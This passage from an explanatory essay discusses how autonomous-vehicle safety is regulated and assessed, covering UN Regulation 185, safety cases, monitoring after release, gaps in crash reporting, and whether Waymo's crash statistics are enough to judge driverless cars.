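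The sister regulation calls for virtual tests, track tests and real driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that Regulation 185 also requires manufacturers to show that their simulators and other test environments are credible, and to run an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. These requirements address the simulation gap more directly than a fixed list of tests would.

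A safety case sets out the reasoning, so an outsider can challenge a weak step. It is much less useful for finding omissions. If nobody at the manufacturer has thought of a hazard, the document won't mention it, and nothing in the text will show that it is missing. The manufacturer also writes the case and wants approval, so much depends on how closely the authority examines it. Officials are still working out how to do this. In November 2026, a UN working group submitted guidance on how to structure safety cases and what evidence to provide, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

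Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after release and report how they perform. Monitoring is most useful when the safety case makes predictions that can turn out wrong. If the engineers predicted that the yard vehicle would need to brake hard for a pedestrian once in 1,000 trips, but it does so five times in 1,000, some assumption about the yard or the vehicle was mistaken. The engineers can then look for the mistake before anyone is hurt.

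National data are often too poor for this kind of checking. The American authorities require companies to report crashes but not how far their cars have driven. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so IIHS researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. They also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records. They think the current reporting system can't support continuous monitoring of a much larger number of driverless cars.

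Monitoring individual vehicles may also miss faults that affect many at once. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding to the UN rules an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The plan would limit the damage from a fault that got past the tests, for example by having every car pull over safely after a bad software update.

### Whether statistics are enough

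Some people think a large enough crash record should be enough to judge a driverless car's decisions. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by consistent data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or a single incident. Waymo argues that its cars meet many difficult situations, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles, and that their crash rates could not be so low if they handled these situations badly. Doctors similarly prescribe drugs based on trials, without knowing exactly how a drug will act in each patient.

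Li and colleagues reply that crashes per mile can be a superficial measure, because a car can follow another down an empty road for hours without making a difficult decision. They would count the conflicts a vehicle faced and record how each one ended. Their objection is strong against a company that reports only how far its cars have driven, but weaker against Waymo's comparison, because human drivers on the same streets also cover easy miles.

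A more serious difficulty is that relying on crash statistics means assuming future driving will resemble past driving. A new software version, a new city or a new kind of roadworks can break that assumption for every car in the fleet on the same day. Human drivers also meet new situations, but they don't all make the same mistake at once. A new system also has the shortest record when someone has to decide whether to release it. Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough before release, using its own tests and safety case rather than its crash comparison. It later uses the crash record to check whether that process worked.

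Waiting for firmer guarantees could also do harm. New human drivers get a licence without proof that they are safe in every situation. A RAND Corporation study cited by Waymo found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That is a good reason not to require proof for every rare case, but it doesn't justify skipping an inexpensive test of a known hazard, such as a row of cones across a lane.

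The statistics are strong enough to show that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than average drivers do, but not that a car will handle the next unusual closure. They are also very weak evidence of whether it decides as a particular person would have wanted. Match scores for triage systems are averages too, so they can hide disagreement in individual cases. If the delivery vehicle drives over the empty crossing at full speed for ten years and never hits anyone, its crash record will be perfect, but the engineers will have to ask people to find out that they now avoid walking there.
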